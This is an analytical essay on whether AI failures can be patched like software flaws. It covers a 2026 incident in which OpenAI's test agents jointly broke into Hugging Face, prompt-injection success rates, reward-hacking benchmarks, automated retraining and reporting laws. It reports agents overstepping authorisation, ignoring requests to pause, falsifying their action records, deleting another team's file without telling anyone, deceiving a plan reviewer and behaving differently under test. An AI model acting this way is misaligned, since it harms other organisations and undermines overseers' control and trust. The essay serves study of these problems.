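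The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so they could have got full marks by submitting what they had, without breaking into another company.

The agents divided up the work, and a few of them coordinated hundreds of others. When agents had little time left, recruiters persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but provide information for the rest. A human gang would have trouble finding such volunteers. But the agents also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause, so the attack was far from perfectly organised.

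Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical". A few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the agents using the board while the attack was under way joined in, and the refusals that OpenAI quotes were private reasoning or messages to other agents, not warnings to people. This fits the worry about copies, since among 700 humans someone would almost certainly have told the police.

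OpenAI set the inquiry's scope, which excluded the earlier signs and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

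### Cheating or rebelling

In its first account, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, the agents were cheating on a test in an extreme way and had not turned against anyone. The evidence about motives mostly supports this. Some agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions, but they did it to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the inquiry, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

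Fortune went further and suggested that the models may not have thought of their actions as cheating. The transcripts released later contradict that. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped because it had no permission, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO". Some gave up on their own tasks to gain access and information that might be useful to the group, which is not quite the same as cheating on a test.

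Barak had published a hopeful theory about such behaviour on 13 July, the day Hugging Face locked the agents out and before the public knew about it. He argued in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may do its task in a forbidden way but doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If so, people can use one AI to monitor another without worrying that the two will conspire.

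The breach casts some doubt on the second step. It grew out of the task, as Barak would expect, but hundreds of agents with different tasks adopted one another's goals after reading a few messages. A monitor also has to read messages, so it might be swayed in the same way. Monitoring may still work well in practice. OpenAI had not been running its monitors on these tests, but when it later ran them on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That result may slightly overstate how well the monitors work, because by then OpenAI knew what it was looking for.

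### Reassurance and warning

An optimist can point out that the damage was small and that ordinary repairs fixed it. Hugging Face detected the agents, locked them out and rebuilt its machines within days. OpenAI reported the flaws the agents had used to the software's maker, put its largest planned training run on hold, and made monitoring compulsory for tests like these. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products can make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. Under the iterative view, this is how things should go, with a survivable failure followed by improvements.

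The same dates can also support a pessimistic view. OpenAI had already found and repaired a breach on 5 July, but within about a day of restarting its tests, the agents were talking to each other again by another route. Staff had looked into the agents' activity in June and let the test continue, so better alarms alone would not have been enough. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

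The lockout on 13 July also did less to stop the attack than it seems, because most of the attack's coordinators had stopped the day before. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process had ended the coordinators' runs, apparently without anyone knowing about the attack. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so their part in the attack ended when their runs did. This is good evidence that the need for chips and electricity still limits AI systems. It also shows why an agent with a longer-term goal might try to copy itself elsewhere before its run ends.

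The agents' aims kept the damage small. They were trying to pass a test and had no reason to alter the models that Hugging Face supplies to a great many companies. An intruder who altered those models could have reached Hugging Face's users, much as the attackers behind NotPetya reached the customers of a tax program, though it isn't clear that the agents' access would have allowed this. Thieves' and spies' aims have usually limited the harm they do too, but an AI's aims depend on training that developers don't yet fully control.

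OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and expects other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. OpenAI's repairs will not protect anyone from those models.

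## Can the failures of AI systems be patched as software flaws are?

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI mostly repaired things around its models, such as its network, its monitoring and its rules for staff. Changing how a model itself behaves is a different kind of job. Software repair works when five conditions hold, and Heartbleed shows what each of them means:

- **Someone notices the failure.** An engineer at Google found the flaw while reviewing code.
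- **Engineers can reproduce it.** Anyone could trigger it by sending a short message with a false length.
- **They can find the cause.** A check on the length was missing.
- **They can fix it without breaking much else.** The new check discarded bad messages and left good ones alone.
- **They can get the fix to everyone.** This was the weak point, because many machines had no one maintaining them.

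AI systems do best on the last condition. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, so patch lag almost disappears. In 2025, for example, researchers found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw received a CVE number like any other vulnerability (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install. But when anyone can download a model, its developer can't recall the copies people already have.

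The other four conditions are harder to meet. A program crash is obvious, but a dishonest answer can look like a good one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI used another language model to look for the cheating and warns that it may have missed some.

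Reproducing a failure is harder because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may fail once and then behave well. Testers measure how often a failure happens, and they easily miss rare ones. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A product with ten million uses a day would produce about a thousand of these failures daily.

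### Why retraining differs from editing a line

The airline whose passengers changed their tickets after boarding could add a rule against this to its booking system, and a programmer could check that the rule covered every passenger. If a language model handled the bookings, developers would train it on many examples of refusing such changes. Training slightly adjusts many of the model's billions of numbers to make a refusal more likely. Afterwards the model would probably refuse in similar cases, but nobody could check exactly what it had learned. It might still allow the change if a passenger asked in Welsh, or it might start refusing passengers who were still at the gate.

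For a case this simple, the airline should keep the old rule and not let the model override it. Developers add such controls outside the model where they can, but no one can write a simple rule against flattery or deception.

Retraining can also make something else worse. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give the example of training a model to answer consistently, which can reinforce its existing bad tendencies. Updates can also undo earlier progress. The blogger cozypet points out that Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.8 to be less robust against prompt injection than Opus 4.7, though safeguards outside the model made up for it. Ordinary software patches sometimes break things as well, but a programmer can usually find the line responsible and restore it.

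### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the closest parallel to the insecure internet, because it is a well-known flaw that has no complete fix and affects widely used products. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a hotel's reviews, and one review contains an order to forward the user's emails to a stranger. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the review all reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which parts to obey.

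The website that elspood tested every year had a similar problem, but encoding visitors' text would have solved it because browsers follow fixed rules. Developers can only train a language model to ignore orders in a web page, which makes it very likely to ignore them but doesn't guarantee that it will. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

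Defences have improved quickly all the same. In late 2025, a single very strong attack got through to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With ten attempts, attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time, and with 100 attempts 63%. Rival models did worse. By July 2026 the best result on a test by the security company Gray Swan was 0.2% for one attempt. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives the figures for attackers who had 15 attempts:

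| Model | Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The two tests may have used different attacks, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the change since 2025. Within the July test, Opus 5 still did much better than Opus 4.8, while OpenAI's newer model did only slightly better than its older one.

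The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. If attempts on Opus 4.5 were independent, each with a 4.7% chance, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% of the time with 100. The measured rate was lower for ten attempts and much lower, at 63%, for 100, so the attempts were not independent. Some targets probably resisted nearly every attack, while others were easy to breach. Still, a 63% success rate offers little comfort to a company that expects a persistent attacker.

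An attacker can also reach many agents with one piece of text. If a million agents read the same poisoned web page and 0.2% follow its instructions, the attacker controls 2,000 of them. This is the kind of low-effort mass attack that Herley expects criminals to prefer, although defenders are likely to notice a page that a million agents visit.

Part of the progress comes from safeguards outside the model. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an attacker that combined many known techniques. Improved safeguards cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. In July 2026 the company reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

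### Zoellner's prediction

In a footnote to *What can we learn from insecure domains?*, Zoellner offered to bet that two years later, in November 2026, AI agents would be vulnerable to "nearly trivial" prompt injection and millions of people would use them anyway for things like spending money.

The forecast about security now looks wrong for the best agents. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people emailed an agent running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The agent had explicit rules against revealing secrets or obeying emails, but any careful user could add them.

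Weaker agents still fit the forecast. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time in Gray Swan's newest tests. Google's latest models were among the strongest.

Results also depend heavily on the test. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) put eight leading models through 147 attacks set in ordinary workplaces, and every model failed most of them. Cohen and Segal's company, Alice, sells AI safety services, so it has an interest in finding problems. But office work may be harder to protect than a single secret. An agent that handles invoices is supposed to act on emails, so it can't ignore every request in them. Cross reports that OpenAI's own October figure for GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robustness against instructions hidden in outside material. The remaining 2.87% is not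 easy to exploit, but it is too high for an agent with free access to a bank account.

Zoellner's forecast about use is harder to score. OpenAI began letting Americans buy goods inside ChatGPT in September 2025, but the buyer had to confirm each purchase. Surveys of AI shopping often count people who only ask a chatbot for advice, which is much less risky than letting it pay. More than a billion people use AI, so probably at least a few million have let an agent spend money, but that is a guess. If most of them approve each payment first, they are being more careful than Zoellner expected.

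On the whole, this episode supports the iterative view. Developers released agents with a known flaw, attackers and testers kept exploiting it, and the better agents became much harder to trick within two years. But the measurements come from human attackers and from attack methods that testers already know, and they include only harm that somebody detects. In a Gray Swan contest, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so a real user would have had no reason to report it. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%.

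### Models that cheat

Misbehaviour that comes from the model itself is a harder test, because no outsider put it there. Developers often train a model by rewarding it when its work passes an automatic check. If the model can pass without doing the work, for instance by altering the check, training may reward that too. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tests each model repeatedly on 25 scenarios. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage it shared with other teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

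| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. The margins of error are also wide. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores means little. But the margins don't explain the difference between 1% and 60%. Capable models evidently don't have to cheat at a high rate, since the most capable ones are near the top of the table.

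Newer models don't always behave better, though. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated tests in which a model was supposed to complete a hacking exercise and could attack systems outside it. GPT-6 Astra attacked those outside systems more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than two months later, has the lowest score in Gray Swan's table. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between, but the two tests measure different things, so the newer model may just be better at the sort of task Gray Swan uses.

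### AI agents that repair other models

Chen and colleagues tried to automate the repair work. They studied ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking, prompt injection and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five AI agents running on Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

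An agent's score depended on three to five tests of the same failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the retraining had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then combined the results using the *geometric mean*, which multiplies the scores and takes the root, instead of the ordinary average. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore had to improve on every test.

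The best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with experience of the failures spent up to eight hours each on their own ideas, which covered seven of the ten. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

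The agents reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. Most of the models were also very small by current standards. In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to retrain an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% in a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

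This supports the iterative view, since it makes retraining against a known failure quick and cheap. Failures that nobody has a test for are harder, because the agents have no test result to improve. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains last through further training on other tasks.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that much alignment research has no clear score and is hard for people to judge. Automated researchers could therefore produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. The developer would then release the next model believing it was safe. Heartbleed also went unnoticed for two years, but once someone pointed it out, any competent programmer could see the mistake.

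### The cause or the visible sign

The filter on elspood's website stopped last year's attack but left the flaw in place. Retraining can fail in the same way, by teaching a model to pass a particular test. Chen and colleagues found that when agents improved a model on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Using several different tests solved much of that problem, which suggests that the retraining had then changed something more general than the model's answers to one kind of question.

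Instructions are a weaker remedy. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with no warning, and 8.5% of the time when given a list of forbidden behaviour and threatened with automatic failure. But four models cheated more under the stricter instructions. Models that stopped searching the web for answers began looking for them in the testing system instead, so the instructions had blocked one method of cheating without removing the tendency to cheat.

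Some models can also tell when they are being tested. During simulated audits, Anthropic examines the insides of its models for signs that a model has recognised the test and changed a real choice because of it. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company doesn't explain how much the choices changed, or in which direction. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a good score overstates how well a repair has worked. Software has occasionally done this too. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, but in that case investigators could find the code responsible.

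Catching a failure may even help spread it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and most copied it even when a label marked it as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Publishing a software patch also helps attackers, but a patched machine is safe from that flaw, whereas these agents were warned about the cheat but not changed to prevent it.

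### Does training fight back?

In *Security Mindset* (2022), elspood doubted that AI researchers would get the many failures that taught programmers how to fix websites, since the first serious AI failure could kill everyone. The researchers would have to imagine failures beforehand. elspood had programmers practise this by writing at least three "abuser stories" for each new feature, such as one about a customer who tries to pay minus $100 and collect a refund.

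Elspood's warning has turned out to be too pessimistic for minor failures. Researchers now have thousands of examples of cheating, and Chen and colleagues could draw on many public tests. The warning may still be right about failures that nobody could correct afterwards, so it matters whether minor and serious failures have the same causes. There is some evidence that they do. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. Faisal also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This is worrying, but it means developers can learn something about dangerous failures by studying mild ones.

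Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5% in 2023, thinks the comparison with computer security is misleading. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks on a network soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. Pope argues that a training method which gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because the training process doesn't adapt to get around it. He grants that users will attack a finished model, but points out that people aren't immune to manipulation either. A decent person can do terrible things under torture but tries to avoid being tortured, and a well-trained AI could likewise try to avoid inputs that would corrupt it.

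Pope is right that training has no intentions. But training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, so it can reinforce behavior that exploits a bad check even when no one is looking for the check's weaknesses. This is how reward hacking arises. The objection also hardly applies to prompt injection, where human attackers do adapt.

It becomes weaker again when AIs do the repairs. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent only resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of these eight attempts ranked near the top. Still, a repairer that tries to get a forbidden plan past its reviewer is the kind of adversary Pope says training lacks.

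Pope also points out that people can usually agree on whether someone has broken a computer system's security, while AI alignment researchers look at the same result and disagree about whether it shows a serious flaw. Pope offers this as a reason not to borrow lessons from security, but such disagreement also makes AI failures harder to repair.

### Who has to report a failure

Anyone can request a number in the CVE catalogue for a vulnerability that has never hurt anybody, which lets engineers repair flaws before they cause harm. The Copilot flaw fitted the catalogue because it affected one product and had a definite fix, but a model's tendency to cheat doesn't fit so easily.

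Volunteers have started to collect such cases. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, most of them from programmers. Nobody has verified the complaints. A language model sorted them and rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 121, or 3.4%, as severe. The list is useful for seeing what goes wrong, but unlike a CVE entry, a complaint doesn't lead to a known fix.

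Developers know about incidents that users never see and don't always disclose them promptly. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) discusses OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki in May, used it as a message board, and posed as one of its administrators. OpenAI appears to have known for months before the public found out in September. Disclosure can also change a company's own judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents.

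California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes developers of the largest models report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage
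- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's law closely but allows only 72 hours. It was due to take effect in January 2027.

The Hugging Face breach killed and injured nobody, so only the rule about deception might have covered it. Even that is doubtful, because most of the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not OpenAI. A developer's model could therefore break into another company without the developer having to report it to either state. The thresholds spare developers from reporting thousands of trivial failures, but they also exclude the near misses from which engineers can learn with the least harm.

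California also keeps the reports it receives confidential. From 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that doesn't name the companies, so a rival developer may learn that something went wrong but not whether its own model has the same fault.

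## How strong is the internet's survival as evidence about AI?

Building a good record of AI failures will take years. For now, the argument that civilization can muddle through rests mainly on the absence of a digital catastrophe. That absence is less reassuring the more likely the internet was to survive this long even if society is fragile.

### Two explanations of the same record

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence. A person gives each explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Evidence that is equally likely under two explanations doesn't favour either one.

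Two explanations of the internet's survival are:

- **Robust:** society can absorb anything a digital attacker does.
- **Fragile:** an attacker with enough skill and the wish to cause a digital catastrophe could do it, so society has depended on nobody like that trying.

Suppose someone considers these equally likely at first. If society is robust, the chance of a clean record is high, say 95%, which leaves some room for a catastrophe that starts by accident. If society is fragile, it is roughly the chance that no able and willing attacker would have tried by now. Most criminals want money, most spies want secrets and most governments fear retaliation, so that chance could easily be 80%. The probability that society is robust is then

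(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%

So the whole history of the internet has moved this person from 50% to 54%. Other numbers give other results:

| Chance of a clean record if society is fragile | Starting belief in "robust" 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 23% | 54% | 83% |
| 50% | 32% | 66% | 88% |
| 10% | 70% | 90% | 97% |

The internet's survival is therefore strong evidence for the optimist only if many people were both able and willing to wreck it. The record of attackers' motives suggests that few were, which favours the upper rows.

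An attack by someone known to have the skill and the will would distinguish the two explanations much better than another quiet decade. Russia's attacks on Ukraine come closest. The lower rows apply if Russia did its best to cripple Ukraine with cyberattacks and failed. But Russia also had missiles, so it may not have tried as hard with cyberattacks as it could have.

A third possible explanation, more awkward for the optimist, is that society can absorb anything a human attacker does but not what a capable misaligned AI would do. A clean record is just as likely under this explanation as under "robust", because nearly all the attackers so far have been human. The record therefore doesn't favor either explanation over the other.

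### Thirty-eight years without a digital catastrophe

Another approach is to treat each year since the Morris worm of 1988 as a trial. If the chance of a digital catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of 38 years without one is

(1 − *p*)³⁸

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 7.6%, so the record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance up to that level.

| Yearly chance | Chance of 38 clean years | Chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years |
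|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 1% |
| 1% | 68% | 10% |
| 2.5% | 38% | 22% |
| 7.6% | 5% | 55% |
| 15% | 0.2% | 80% |

The 7.6% is an upper limit, and lower figures fit the record better. But 38 years is too short to distinguish a yearly chance of 0.1% from one of 1%, and that difference matters a lot to anyone planning for the next century.

Longer records are far more informative. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, describes a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall about the natural risk of human extinction. Our species was about a million times more likely to survive its roughly 200,000 years if the yearly risk was 1 in 100 million than if it was 7 in 100,000.

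All these calculations assume a constant yearly chance, which is a poor assumption for the internet. In 1988 a country could have lost its connection for months without much harm, because hardly anything depended on it. If only the last 20 years count as a real test, the upper limit rises from 7.6% to 14%.

A new kind of attacker breaks the assumption more seriously. The yearly chance of a catastrophe depends on how often someone makes a serious attempt and on how often such attempts succeed. Compare two imaginary societies:

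| | Fragile society | Robust society |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | One every 100 years | One every year |
| Attempts that succeed | All | 1 in 100 |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 1% | 1% |
| Yearly chance with one extra attempt every year | 100% | About 2% |

Both societies would probably have a clean record after 38 years, so counting disasters wouldn't distinguish them. If misaligned agents then added one serious attempt a year, the robust society would be barely affected, while the fragile one would have a catastrophe within a year. Even this assumes the agents are no better at attacking than people are.

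The record of attacks by AI agents acting on their own starts only shortly before the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Even a full year without a catastrophe would rule out only a yearly chance of catastrophe above 95%, at 95% confidence.

### When nobody is left to keep the record

Any civilisation that looks back at its past will find that it survived, however dangerous that past was, because a disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to look back. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate dangers such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that no survivor could observe.

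In their simplest example, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those, so 550 planets still have people. Only 50 of the 550, or 9%, have had an eruption. The true chance, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

In general, if *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the survivors' figure by a factor of

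(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in probabilities estimated from history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this is a mistake. The factor of 5.5 compares the true chance with how often survivors would find an eruption in their past. But survivors need to infer the true chance from what they find, and when they do, their own survival counts as evidence.

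Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, each with a 90% chance of a disaster that kills everyone, and 1,000 safer ones, each with a 10% chance. People survive on about 100 of the dangerous planets and 900 of the safer ones. None of the survivors has had such a disaster, but about nine in ten of them live on a safer planet. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should therefore be about 90% confident that it is a safer one.

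Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth all along. The Martian could have seen life on Earth end but didn't, so Earth's survival is clearly evidence to the Martian that such disasters are rare. A human who knows the same facts should reach the same conclusion. This seems right, although Thomas acknowledges that it depends on disputed assumptions about how people should reason from their own existence.

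The dispute hardly affects the internet's record, because nearly everyone would have survived if a country had lost its computers for months in 2005. With *P* at 50% and *Q* at 99%, the factor is only 1.005. People can therefore count digital catastrophes in the ordinary way, and so far there have been none.

The dispute matters more for the argument that since no technology has killed everyone yet, AI probably won't either. On Thomas's view, humanity's survival is evidence that the old dangers were small. But it is weak evidence about a new danger, and Ćirković and colleagues say that deep history is generally a poor guide to man-made hazards.

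### Is "dangerous but fine" one category?

Ordinary survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical, is a bigger problem for the optimist. In one of Thomas's examples, David finds ten people who have reached 100 on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has died of a heart attack, but this shows little about the diet, because David looked for people who were still alive. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence.

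Zoellner's four examples (cryptocurrency, ordinary computers, AI agents and nuclear weapons) are more like the centenarians David went looking for, because Zoellner chose technologies that looked dangerous and had turned out all right. A fair sample would include some that turned out badly, such as asbestos or the mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

A commenter under Zoellner's post had a more basic objection, that the examples don't form one category and so can't support a general rule.

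Zoellner thought it was easy to write a "just so" story for each case. These stories might be good explanations, but people kept inventing things that enemies ought to have ruined, then using them without much going wrong. Zoellner wanted to know the general law behind this pattern.

The commenter advised Zoellner to take each case separately, make the strongest argument that it should have ended in disaster, and then find out why it didn't. Zoellner clarified that people should find out which methods have worked and how far they apply elsewhere, because this would soon be extremely important. Zoellner did not mean that dangerous things are safe. The commenter answered that the separate explanations already described such methods. Some people keep their cryptocurrency offline, some organisations let only trusted people use their insecure systems, and strong countries use force to stop weaker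 ones from building nuclear weapons. Between five and 100 such cases might be enough to build a theory from.

By that point the two mostly agreed on what to study, but not on how strong the pattern is as evidence. If all four technologies tested the same general ability to cope, a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of a fifth success at (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 83%. If each success had a different cause, the four add almost nothing to the odds of a fifth. The commenter's view that the causes differed fits the evidence better, because the methods on the commenter's list have little in common.

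Another commenter questioned whether the cases had turned out so well. Fraudsters stole roughly $100 billion in pandemic relief money, and the world seems to have come close to nuclear war more than once.

### When trial and error is a sound policy

Even if the internet's record is weak evidence, trial and error could be the best policy for AI. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for trial and error in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* responding to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant a few days earlier. He argued that people can't learn without making errors, and that the steam engine would never have passed a test that demanded proof of safety in advance.

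In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky contrasted *anticipation*, which means preventing harm, usually through central regulation, with *resilience*, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a review of this and several other books, explains that Wildavsky preferred resilience unless people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it, because otherwise they would spend money on the wrong precautions and lose the benefits of whatever they blocked.

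This is probably the best general argument for the iterative view. Nobody can predict well what very capable AI will do, and nobody knows a reliable way to make it safe. Wildavsky's rule therefore implies that developers should rely mostly on resilience.

But Wildavsky also wrote that people must sample the unknown "in small doses". He thought a system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. The internet has worked roughly like this, since thousands of companies can learn from one company's breach. He also relied on backups and competition to spread the risk. Short points out that backups help only if they don't fail for the same reason as the thing they replace. If hospitals, banks and power companies all use copies of one AI model, one fault could affect them all at once.

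Wildavsky himself accepted some limits. In his letter, he wanted to prepare for the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it ever looked likely to dominate the energy supply. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they couldn't recover.

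Short also criticises Wildavsky's argument that, because society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, new things must bring more safety than danger. This closely resembles the argument from the internet's survival. Short replies that much of the improvement came from scientists discovering hazards and governments monitoring public health, and that this work was partly anticipation. People who credit patching alone with the internet's survival similarly overlook the role of banks and the police.

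*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the dangers for which resilience fails. It separates *endurable* disasters, which victims can recover from or learn to cope with, from *terminal* ones, which kill or permanently cripple them. A car theft is endurable for one person, and a recession for a country. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole. It would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become.

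Bostrom argues that trial and error can't work for such risks, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". He adds that people's habits and institutions may be a poor guide because they come from long experience with endurable disasters, including wars and plagues. Society has endured every cyberattack so far, so the internet's whole history involves the kind of risk for which Wildavsky's advice is soundest.

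Almost by definition, an existential disaster leaves no one to learn from it, but people can still learn about the risk from smaller failures and near misses. In 1963, for example, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow because the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled.

So Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree less than their slogans suggest, and a lot depends on how survivable the failures along the way are. If developers need *k* failures to learn how to make a system safe, and society has a chance *s* of surviving each one, the chance of surviving them all is

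*s*ᵏ

The chance of surviving all of 20 failures is 98% if the chance of surviving each is 99.9%, 82% if it is 99%, and only 12% if it is 90%. Software companies could risk hundreds of failures because society was practically certain to survive each one. Trial and error with AI is similarly sound while the systems are weak, but it becomes riskier as each failure gets more dangerous, even if society would probably survive any single one.

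### Reacting too late

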